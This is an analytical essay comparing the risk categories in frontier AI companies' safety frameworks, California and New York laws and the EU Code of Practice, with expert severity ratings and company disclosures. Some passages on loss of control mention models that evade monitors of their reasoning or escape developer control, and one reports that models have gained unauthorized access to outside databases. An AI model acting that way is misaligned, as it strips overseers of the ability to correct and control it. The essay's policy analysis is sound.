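OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails. Severity is a likely candidate, because a manipulated election need not kill or injure anyone. Speed is another, because beliefs usually change slowly. But a slow harm can still qualify if it is impossible to repair, and nobody can restore voters' earlier beliefs and rerun an election. Measuring persuasion is difficult but possible, since OpenAI continues to study how persuasive its models are. The case for exclusion therefore depends mainly on how much damage manipulation could do, and Google DeepMind seems to disagree with OpenAI about that.

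Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, five months after OpenAI's revision. It sets a Critical Capability Level for any ability with a foreseeable path to severe harm, so including manipulation implies that the company thinks such a path exists. METR's example of the danger is malicious interference in elections. OpenAI also reserves its thresholds for severe harm, but it reached the opposite conclusion about manipulation.

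OpenAI's entry for persuasion is one of two in the table rated below "covered". It is rated "not covered" because OpenAI devotes a paragraph to explaining why the subject belongs elsewhere. OpenAI's Research Categories do mention social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) as something an autonomous model might do during an attack. That mention could have earned partial credit if the company had not excluded persuasion by name.

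Anthropic has no such paragraph, but it recommends that developers collect evidence that their models lack the "propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users", and it expects to meet that standard itself. This covers a model that manipulates people on its own initiative, but not a political campaign that uses a model to manipulate voters. The entry is therefore "partly covered", although a stricter rule that required a separate category would leave it empty. Anthropic gets more credit for one bullet point than OpenAI gets for describing several kinds of real work, which is a little absurd. This happens because the table records what a framework requires, and a company can do a lot of work that its framework does not require.

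OpenAI has not reversed its decision. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August it announced that it would revise the framework, but the changes it described concern security, monitoring and alignment during training. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also mentioned work on a framework for training. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 include no new version of the Preparedness Framework. They include an October 29 update to the Model Spec, which may have changed OpenAI's rule on political manipulation. Google DeepMind's category was still in place when METR made its list in December 2025, and researchers still used version 3.0 of its framework in their July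 2026 comparison.

OpenAI has rules about persuasion and investigates violations, so persuasion is not an orphan risk there. But in April 2025 the company removed the persuasion threshold from its framework, which no longer requires it to hold back a new model because of a persuasion test score, however high.

### Shared categories with different thresholds

The frameworks can differ greatly even on a risk marked "covered" three times. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published on July 20, 2026, Anterola and three co-authors examine cyberattack, biological risk and automated AI research, which they describe as the three categories the main companies track. Their own comparison shows that this overstates the coverage of cyberattack. Anthropic's 2025 policy named the danger but put off setting a threshold, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped it without settling the question. Anthropic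 still tests for cyber abilities, but its policy does not tie the results to any safeguards.

Of the other two companies, OpenAI has a High cyber threshold and Google DeepMind has a single one, and both describe a model that gives substantial help with large attacks on defended targets. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it would add. If a model can automate an attack on an ordinary company's network, but criminals can already buy equally good attacks cheaply, the model might reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI also has a Critical level, which has no equivalent at either of the other companies.

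Anterola and co-authors propose converting these thresholds into a common unit, the expected harm per year. For each type of attack, the calculation is

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The harm that AI adds is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. The researchers then multiply the harm with AI by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's service, less than 1 for tighter access, and can be more than 1 if the company publishes the weights.

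The researchers start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, they calculate that a company would have to limit effective access to about 1.5% of what the public would have to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies roughly $67 billion a year of added harm under public access ($1 billion ÷ 0.015). The figure depends heavily on the researchers' guesses about attack numbers and success rates, as they acknowledge. It illustrates that how a company releases a model can matter as much as what the model can do, and a threshold based on ability alone doesn't account for this.

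They also propose a minimum threshold that does not depend on the dollar figures. It uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model released before 2026 completed the whole attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Under the proposal, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero, with the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed in advance.

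To avoid reacting to a fluke, Anterola and co-authors require the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the true rate, to be above zero. This requirement adds less protection than it seems to, because with their chosen method, Clopper–Pearson, a single success is enough to meet it. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.3%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that really succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.95^10), and a company could then treat it as below the threshold.

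The researchers conclude that the public evidence on biological risk is too limited to support any number. All three companies have thresholds for this risk, but outsiders have no good way to compare how strict they are.

Automated AI research is an easier case because the companies can express their thresholds as a rate of progress. The researchers propose a common minimum that they say already fits the language of all three companies. Above that minimum, the thresholds differ. Anthropic's is double the earlier pace of progress. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The two figures are not strictly comparable because their baselines differ, but a model that only doubled the pace would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably fall well short of OpenAI's.

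## Risks named in documents written to comply with the law

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattack, and OpenAI's has none for persuasion. Each company addresses the missing risk in a second document, written to meet its legal duties. California and the European Union already impose such duties, and New York's rules take effect on January 1, 2027.

### California's Senate Bill 53

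California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes the new one as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

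The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects. A company must describe how it applies industry standards, sets thresholds, adds safeguards, reviews them before a release, uses outside assessors and updates the framework. It must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights, responds to safety incidents, makes sure its staff follow these procedures, and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

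Nearly all of this concerns "catastrophic risk", and a harm has to pass two tests to count. One is size. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The other is what the model does in that incident. It must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
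- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere and harm from the federal government's lawful activity. It also does not count a fall in a company's share price as lost property.

Suppose that conversations with a chatbot contributed to sixty suicides over a year. The total would be above fifty, but each death would be a separate incident, and the model would have done none of the things on the list. Biased hiring decisions affecting a million applicants would fail both tests too. The cyberattack clause also seems to exclude an attack on a hospital network in which a criminal directs the model through every step, no matter how many patients die, because the criminal is supplying human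 oversight.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company these duties apply to. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The state does get some information directly from companies, which must report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and, normally every three months, send it a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the companies write those reports themselves, so the objection largely stands.

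### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on December 19, 2025, and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments brought the law into line with California's.

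The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the exclusions. It therefore adds no new risks, but it is stricter about the ones it shares with California's law. A company must describe its procedures "in detail", report a critical incident within 72 hours, file a disclosure statement every two years, and help pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law.

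The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original figures were $10 million and $30 million. The new office's power to make rules could matter more than the fines, because the office can require further reports without new legislation.

Both state laws face some risk from the federal government. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but California's law, under its own provisions, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

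### The EU's Code of Practice

The European approach has no minimum number of deaths and no dollar figure. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, describes a systemic risk as one that a developer could foresee doing harm on a large scale. The harm may be to health, to safety, to security, to people's basic rights or to society as a whole. A company always has to assess four such risks:

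- **Cyber offence:** enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by making them much easier for criminals to carry out
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** enabling attacks or accidents with such materials
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the behavior or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting

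A hospital attack in which a criminal directs the model could fall under the first of these, since the European definition does not require the model to act alone.

The company must then look for other risks. In METR's template, it starts by reviewing possible harms in all five areas, using outside research, its own monitoring and reports of serious incidents. It selects further risks based on whether they come from the model's advanced abilities and could do significant damage at scale. The August 2025 version of the template also mentions how fast the harm would develop and whether anyone could repair it. The company considers the model's tendencies, such as bias, and the conditions of its use, such as the number of users. It must set separate tiers for each risk it selects and decide whether that risk is acceptable.

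Emotional dependence on chatbots could plausibly qualify through this process, because it concerns public health and popular chatbots have many users. The Code therefore lets an orphan risk gain an owner without a change in the law, which California's fixed list does not. The weakness of the Code's approach is that the company chooses which risks to add. METR's August version included examples such as economic security, freedom of expression and concentration of power, but the November version left them out. A company working from the later version would find four specified risks but no specific examples of others.

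Even so, a required process improves on how some companies chose the risks in their voluntary frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found that Google DeepMind attributed its choice to "early research" and described no formal method.

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding, and the European Commission enforces them through its AI Office. In *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, Marchetti put the start of enforcement about ten weeks after May 28, 2026, or early August.

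### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has a compliance framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It announced the framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to explain how it would meet California's law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). As Anthropic described it then, the framework covers cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. It uses tiers to judge a model's abilities against these risks.

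Anthropic assigned tiers to cyberattack risks and to nuclear and radiological risks in its compliance framework, two months before it rewrote its voluntary policy. Anyone who read only the rewritten policy could conclude that the company had stopped managing those risks. Automated AI research has its own threshold in the voluntary policy but is absent from Anthropic's list of what the compliance framework covers. The section on loss of control may deal with some of it.

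Anthropic keeps two documents so that its voluntary policy can reflect its own view of best practice, even where that differs from the law. In the February rewrite, Anthropic added that it wanted to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". Here the company comes close to admitting that it puts some risks in the compliance framework because it has to. This supports the idea that differences between documents reveal priorities, at least when both documents come from the same company.

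### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, covers both California's law and the EU's Code. It is a clearer example because readers can compare it line by line with the Preparedness Framework.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers; the upper two closely match High and Critical |
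| Cyberattack | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers; the upper two closely match High and Critical |
| AI self-improvement | High and Critical thresholds | Included under loss of control |
| Loss of control | Mostly research, no thresholds | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research, no thresholds | Named, but without specific tiers |
| Manipulation | Left to other policies | Named, but without tiers |
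| Discrimination, privacy, emotional dependence, job loss | No thresholds | Not named as risks |

The legal document differs most from the voluntary framework on loss of control. A model reaches the second tier if it can do an expert's work on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. At the third tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, but they are still more specific than anything on the subject in the voluntary framework.

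OpenAI defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behavior, including influence operations and election interference, but sets no capability level that would call for stronger safeguards. It says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. This view has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on how many accounts and messages someone controls as well as on how persuasive the model is. But monitoring starts only after release, so it gives OpenAI no reason to withhold a model.

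The missing tiers are awkward because the Code asks for measurable tiers for each systemic risk a company identifies. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of its framework for the EU, so a fuller, unpublished version may contain them.

The two documents also differ greatly on how severe a harm must be. The voluntary framework covers harms involving thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the legal document includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. (OpenAI writes "fatalities", although California's law also counts serious injuries.) Including much smaller harms should bring in weaker models, but the upper tiers for biology and cyberattack are nearly the same as the old thresholds. OpenAI seems to have adopted the law's definition of catastrophe but kept its own view of which models are dangerous.

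OpenAI's reasons for having two documents resemble Anthropic's. The Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, may go beyond the law, and does not depend on how much computing power went into a model. OpenAI said in the announcement that the compliance document applies the relevant parts of that approach to "specific regulatory obligations".

### Which duties are firmer

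The compliance documents are easier to enforce legally than the voluntary ones. California can fine OpenAI for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, but there is no direct penalty for breaking its Preparedness Framework. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could probably apply to a voluntary policy the company was ignoring.

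Voluntary promises are often more demanding than the documents written to comply with the law. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 under the Critical rule in its Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework bars the release of a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it is vaguer about development. A model "may be approved" for further work if the risk is acceptable, and the framework does not explicitly require development to stop at the third tier.

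Anthropic's voluntary policy also goes further than the law on outside review. California requires a company to describe how it uses third parties. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has had the power to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

So a company can be fined for breaking the vaguer promise but not the more exact one, which gives it a good reason to keep exact promises out of the compliance document. Anthropic and OpenAI give other, plausible reasons, but the incentive exists whatever they intend.

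Anthropic welcomed California's law because it meant that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments later. The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's best-known policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, showed a limit to this protection. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complains that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and replacing them with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. GovAI was more forgiving, and preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. California's requirement to justify a material change applies to the framework a company publishes under the law. Anthropic had published a separate document for that purpose, so the requirement did not cover the Responsible Scaling Policy, though Anthropic explained the rewrite anyway.

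### How a legal list gives a risk an owner

OpenAI's compliance document makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for following California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for following the EU's Code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Manipulation is on the EU's list, so those directors now have to answer for a risk that OpenAI's voluntary framework leaves to other policies. They have no set threshold for acting on it, which makes their ownership of the risk rather weak.

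California might also be able to enforce part of the European list. The state's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation, but OpenAI put manipulation in the document that state law requires it to follow. The Attorney General could argue that ignoring that part breaks the law. OpenAI would no doubt answer that the state's powers cover only catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The text also has no tiers, which leaves little to enforce.

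California law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously, send them monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. The law doesn't provide this channel for an employee who studies emotional dependence, though general whistleblower protections still apply.

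A listed risk can also become easier to measure. In their November 2026 report for Carnegie, Ziosi and co-authors describe the aim of California's law as producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies gain the power to check those disclosures. After a few years of incident reports and published assessments, officials should know much more about the listed risks, which could help a great deal with those risks but not with others.

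### How a list can narrow attention

OpenAI says it identified its systemic risks through a holistic process that drew on its own research, outside experts and governments. The process produced the same four risks that the Code names. Those may be the only four that qualify, or the company may have stopped looking once it had satisfied the list. The document does not describe any risk that the company considered and rejected.

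California's list will be slow to change. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year and recommend updates. It has no such duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the harms the law covers.

Incident reports have the same limit. Ziosi and co-authors note that models have already gained unauthorized access to outside databases, and they want California to make sure it is told enough about serious incidents. Under the current definition, a developer would usually not have to report a break-in that injures nobody and causes no catastrophe, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

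They also think that California will have to respond to AI that fully automates AI research, which is not on the state's list. Anthropic (2026) proposes a federal law that would include it. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four risks behind the proposal as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software weaknesses, loss of control and automated AI research. The list leaves out manipulation, and when a company helps write the next legal list, the risks it omits can be left out of other companies' documents too.

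There is a reasonable case for short lists. Hochul complained that the duties in the original New York bill were too broad and unspecific, and a law requiring companies to manage every possible harm would probably produce many pages of vague assurances. Other laws deal with some of the harms left off the lists, including discrimination and privacy violations, and both SB 53 and the New York law leave companies' other legal duties in place.

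Outside auditors could look at a wider range of risks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with access to confidential information examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or user data, and "emergent social phenomena", such as people becoming addicted to AI or getting its help to harm themselves. An auditor would check a company's claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. A company like OpenAI has no threshold for emotional dependence in its safety framework and no entry for it in its compliance document. The auditor would have to look for a standard in the company's other policies or in industry practice, and there may not be one.

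## Which risks experts rate as severe, and what large companies do about them

To show that a risk is an orphan, meaning a serious risk that nobody has taken on, a researcher needs evidence of how bad the harm could be, some view of who ought to manage it, and evidence that those people aren't doing so. An empty row in the table of safety frameworks isn't enough on its own.

Two studies led by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cover part of this topic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists how severe each of 24 AI risks could be and who should address it. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues checked which of those risks the world's largest companies mention publicly. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for both studies and reviewed their designs,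 but the researchers say it did not influence the results.

### How the experts rated the risks

The first study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the written reasons, and could change their own ratings. This let people correct ratings based on a misread definition, and anonymity kept them from deferring to well-known experts. Some participants might also have moved toward the middle just because they saw the group's ratings. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

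The list of risks comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists into 24 kinds. These include familiar risks, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, and some less familiar ones. "Power centralization" means that AI concentrates power and wealth among those who control it. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race to build AI at the expense of safety. "Multi-agent risks" arise when AI systems interact, for instance by colluding or setting off failures in one another. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 were qualified to judge the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 to judge environmental harm.

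Each expert scored severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. The middle level, "substantial", covers up to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" goes up to a million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or a comparable disaster of another kind, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. An incident that killed 60 people would be only "substantial" on this scale, though it would be large enough to count as catastrophic under California's law.

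The researchers then turned the percentages into a single score from 1 to 5:

expected severity = 1 × P(negligible) + 2 × P(minor) + 3 × P(substantial) + 4 × P(severe) + 5 × P(catastrophic)

In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert assigns probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% to five severity levels, scored 1 to 5, which gives an average of 2.55. An expert who is certain of substantial harm gives a risk a 3, but so does one who sees an even chance of negligible harm and catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is therefore worth looking at separately.

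### The most and least severe risks

These are the five risks with the highest scores if companies and governments carry on as they are:

| Risk | Expected severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | Chance of severe or catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 53.9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 53.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 50.0% |
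| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 49.6% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 51.9% |

The first and third risks overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others, while "dangerous capabilities" also covers mass harm from an AI system that malfunctions or pursues its own goals. The order within the top five means little because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The chances of catastrophe differ more, though their margins of error are wide (16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities).

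At the bottom, toxic content has a 29.3% chance of doing severe or catastrophic harm by 2030. Next come poor transparency at 31.7%, multi-agent risks at 34.0%, unequal performance across groups of people at 34.9%, and overreliance on AI at 35.0%. So the experts gave even the mildest risk on the list almost a three in ten chance of causing severe harm within five years. Anyone who uses these ratings to decide which neglected risks matter will find that they rule out almost nothing. (The researchers left AI welfare, the possible suffering of AI systems themselves, out of the main results because experts had interpreted the question in different ways.)

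The experts also rated a second scenario, in which companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Expected severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7%, but it stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario description short, so different experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

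The percentages are probably too high. The participants study AI risk for a living, many volunteered, and they rated risks in their own fields. Such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though a catastrophe there meant 800 million deaths rather than one million. Comparing the risks is more useful than the percentages themselves, at least for those at the top and bottom of the list.

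The experts disagreed on severity, and especially on how likely the worst outcomes were for risks with no historical precedent, such as power centralization. A separate question let each expert name up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of the experts chose it, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got about 12.5%. Overreliance ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity, so the experts may worry about some harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

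### Who the experts think should act

Participants rated how responsible seven kinds of people and organizations are for each risk, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). They had to consider who should lead on the problem, who has the skills and resources to deal with it, and who contributes to the harm.

The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave users and the wider public middling or low responsibility scores, although they thought these groups were the most vulnerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares this to air travel and medicine, where the public is exposed to the danger but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. Liability and enforceable standards give the responsible parties in those industries a reason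 to act, but AI has few equivalents so far.

Experts agreed more here, but mostly at the extremes. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most were exactly on it. Experts often reached consensus when they thought someone was primarily responsible, and less often when they thought the responsibility was moderate. More data would not settle all of these disputes. One participant compared a general-purpose developer to a knife maker, who can prevent stabbings only by selling blunt knives, and wanted users to take more responsibility for discrimination. Another pointed out that many smaller developers switch on the bias detection that comes with their cloud service and trust it to work, which makes the cloud company highly responsible.

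The average score for general-purpose developers is at least 4.0 for every risk with a reported score, so the experts consider these developers responsible for practically all the risks on the list. If any of these risks are orphans, it is because the developers have not accepted that responsibility.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

The second study covers 200 companies: the 100 largest in the world by market value on December 15, 2025, and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for 165 AI-related terms. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then classified the 7,085 matching passages. In one passage, Intel warns that language models can amplify social biases and that people can manipulate the models into writing phishing emails. This counts as acknowledging both discrimination and fraud.

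To check the model's coding, people independently coded 500 of the passages. The model's judgments of whether a passage acknowledged any risk matched theirs more closely (kappa of 0.64 to 0.88) than their judgments matched each other's (0.43 to 0.72). A human reviewer then made the final decision on every company and risk.

A company counts as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognizes that the risk exists or is relevant, even if it describes no response. *Unmitigated?* was meant to match each company's measures to the risks they address, but the researchers dropped this plan because companies almost never described a measure in enough detail to tell which risk it was for, and because coders couldn't agree on how to classify the measures. The paper gives only the number of companies that reported any measure against AI risk, which was 71 of the top 100. Only 68 acknowledged any of the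 24 risks, so at least three companies reported a measure without acknowledging any of those risks.

The other 32 of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest thousand, Saeri and colleagues put the share at 62%, plus or minus eight points. In the top 100, 41 companies mentioned discrimination, 35 weapons and cyberattacks, 29 fraud, 26 loss of privacy and 25 the devaluation of human creativity. None mentioned power centralization or competitive dynamics. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch information company, was the only company in the whole sample to mention racing, warning that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive.

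The researchers found no link between how severe experts think a risk is and how many companies mention it (a rank correlation of −0.16, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none). But companies were more likely to mention a risk if experts thought their own industry was vulnerable to it. Many seem to be writing about threats to themselves. Most of the printed examples on human creativity concern intellectual property. Disney notes that copyright protection for AI-generated work is uncertain, and Qualcomm notes that it could lose its own rights by using AI. Under loss of privacy, the investment firm Blackstone worries that someone will type confidential information into an AI tool and that competitors will obtain it. These are reasonable things for a company to tell its investors, but they give little evidence of whether it takes responsibility for harm to an illustrator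 or a customer.

### Results by role

The researchers sorted companies by what they do with AI, and one company can have several roles. The table shows the share of top-100 companies in each role that acknowledged a risk, with the experts' score for that role's responsibility in brackets.

| Role | Companies | Discrimination | Multi-agent risks | Power centralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developers | 13 | 85% (4.6) | 8% (4.7) | 0% (4.2) |
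| Specialized developers | 53 | 49% (4.1) | 2% (4.6) | 0% (3.2) |
| Infrastructure providers | 25 | 48% (2.4) | 4% (3.3) | 0% (3.5) |
| Deployers | 96 | 43% (4.3) | 1% (4.7) | 0% (3.7) |

Specialized developers build AI for a particular use, such as Tesla's cars or Eli Lilly's drug research. Infrastructure providers supply chips, computing power or data, and deployers use AI in their products or operations. IBM was the only company in the top 100 to mention multi-agent risks, and it has all four roles, so all four percentages for those risks come from it. It warned that AI agents running in the background could open covert channels.

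General-purpose developers named the most risks, averaging 8.1 compared with 3.0 for deployers. Even so, only two of the thirteen acknowledged misalignment, while eleven acknowledged discrimination. The experts gave general-purpose developers a score of 4.9 for misalignment.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that companies are no more likely to acknowledge the risks they are most responsible for than other risks. This is hard to test for general-purpose developers, because their responsibility scores all fall between 4.0 and 4.9. Infrastructure providers are a better test, since their scores range from 2.4 to 4.8. Nearly half of them mention discrimination, for which the experts consider them barely responsible. But 40% also mention environmental harm, their highest-scoring risk, so their choices aren't completely unrelated to responsibility.

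### Silence in public documents

The sample includes many companies that don't write safety frameworks, such as Nestlé, Saudi Aramco and McDonald's, and 96 of the top 100 count as AI deployers. Coca-Cola, for example, has little reason to discuss collusion between AI systems in its annual report, whatever it uses AI for. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because the sample contains only publicly traded companies. Five of the twelve companies with published frameworks are in the sample: Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

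The results for those five need some caution. The researchers left out model cards, the documents that developers publish with individual models, although these are a natural place to report tests for misalignment. Their examples from Google's safety framework come from the May 2024 version, which treated misaligned AI as something that might need additional components later. By the time of the search in early 2026, version 3.0 had a category for it. The study also shows no company in NVIDIA's industry group acknowledging dangerous capabilities, even though NVIDIA has a safety framework. The reviewers may have filed its passages under weapons and cyberattacks, or the search may have missed the document.

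Saeri and colleagues say they have probably underestimated what companies do, because they looked only at public documents. In June 2026 they emailed companies a link to the list of documents they had found and asked for corrections. The emails reached 173 companies, and 16 replied, which is too few to confirm that the record is complete.

Their better argument is that a company gives up very little by saying a risk is relevant. It can admit that attackers might target its AI systems without describing its defenses. If it stays silent, outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that does nothing. Outsiders can also make the opposite error, since companies sometimes publish good-sounding statements instead of changing what they do.

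The researchers want companies to state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. Every large company would report on a few common risks, and some would add risks specific to their industry or role. A bank would cover fraud, for example, and any company deploying AI would cover multi-agent risks. They model this on climate reporting in countries such as Britain, where listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe after they were required to publish their emissions in annual reports.

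### Three risks put to the test

Discrimination is serious enough to qualify as an orphan risk, with a 39.4% chance of severe or catastrophic harm, but it isn't one because companies mention it more than any other risk. Some also have rules about it. In its code of ethics, L'Oréal discusses a skin-analysis tool that works less well on certain skin tones, and tells staff not to put it on the market. This doesn't prove that companies manage discrimination well, but it does show that people in many of them regard it as part of their job.

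Multi-agent risks fit the definition much better. They rank near the bottom for severity, but experts still give them a one in three chance of causing severe harm. The experts gave three different roles scores of 4.6 or 4.7, so almost everyone involved is supposed to take the lead, yet only IBM has raised the subject publicly. Saeri and colleagues warn of this problem, in which many organizations share a responsibility and none takes it on. The main doubt is about timing, because most of the company documents date from 2025 or earlier, when fewer companies had groups of AI agents working together. Later reports may differ.

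The case for calling power centralization an orphan risk is stronger on severity and more complicated on responsibility. It is among the five most severe risks, and no company in the sample mentions it. The silence is easy to explain, because a company that wrote that it might become too powerful would give competition authorities evidence to use against it. But it is hard to believe that these companies are quietly working on the problem, since solving it could well mean limiting their own growth. One expert called the risk stubborn because the companies that develop AI are often in the best position to profit from it.

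Power centralization is therefore an orphan risk among the largest listed companies. Others may still take responsibility for it, since governments can use competition law against it and neither study examined what governments do. Anthropic, which isn't in the sample, addresses part of the risk in its own policy.

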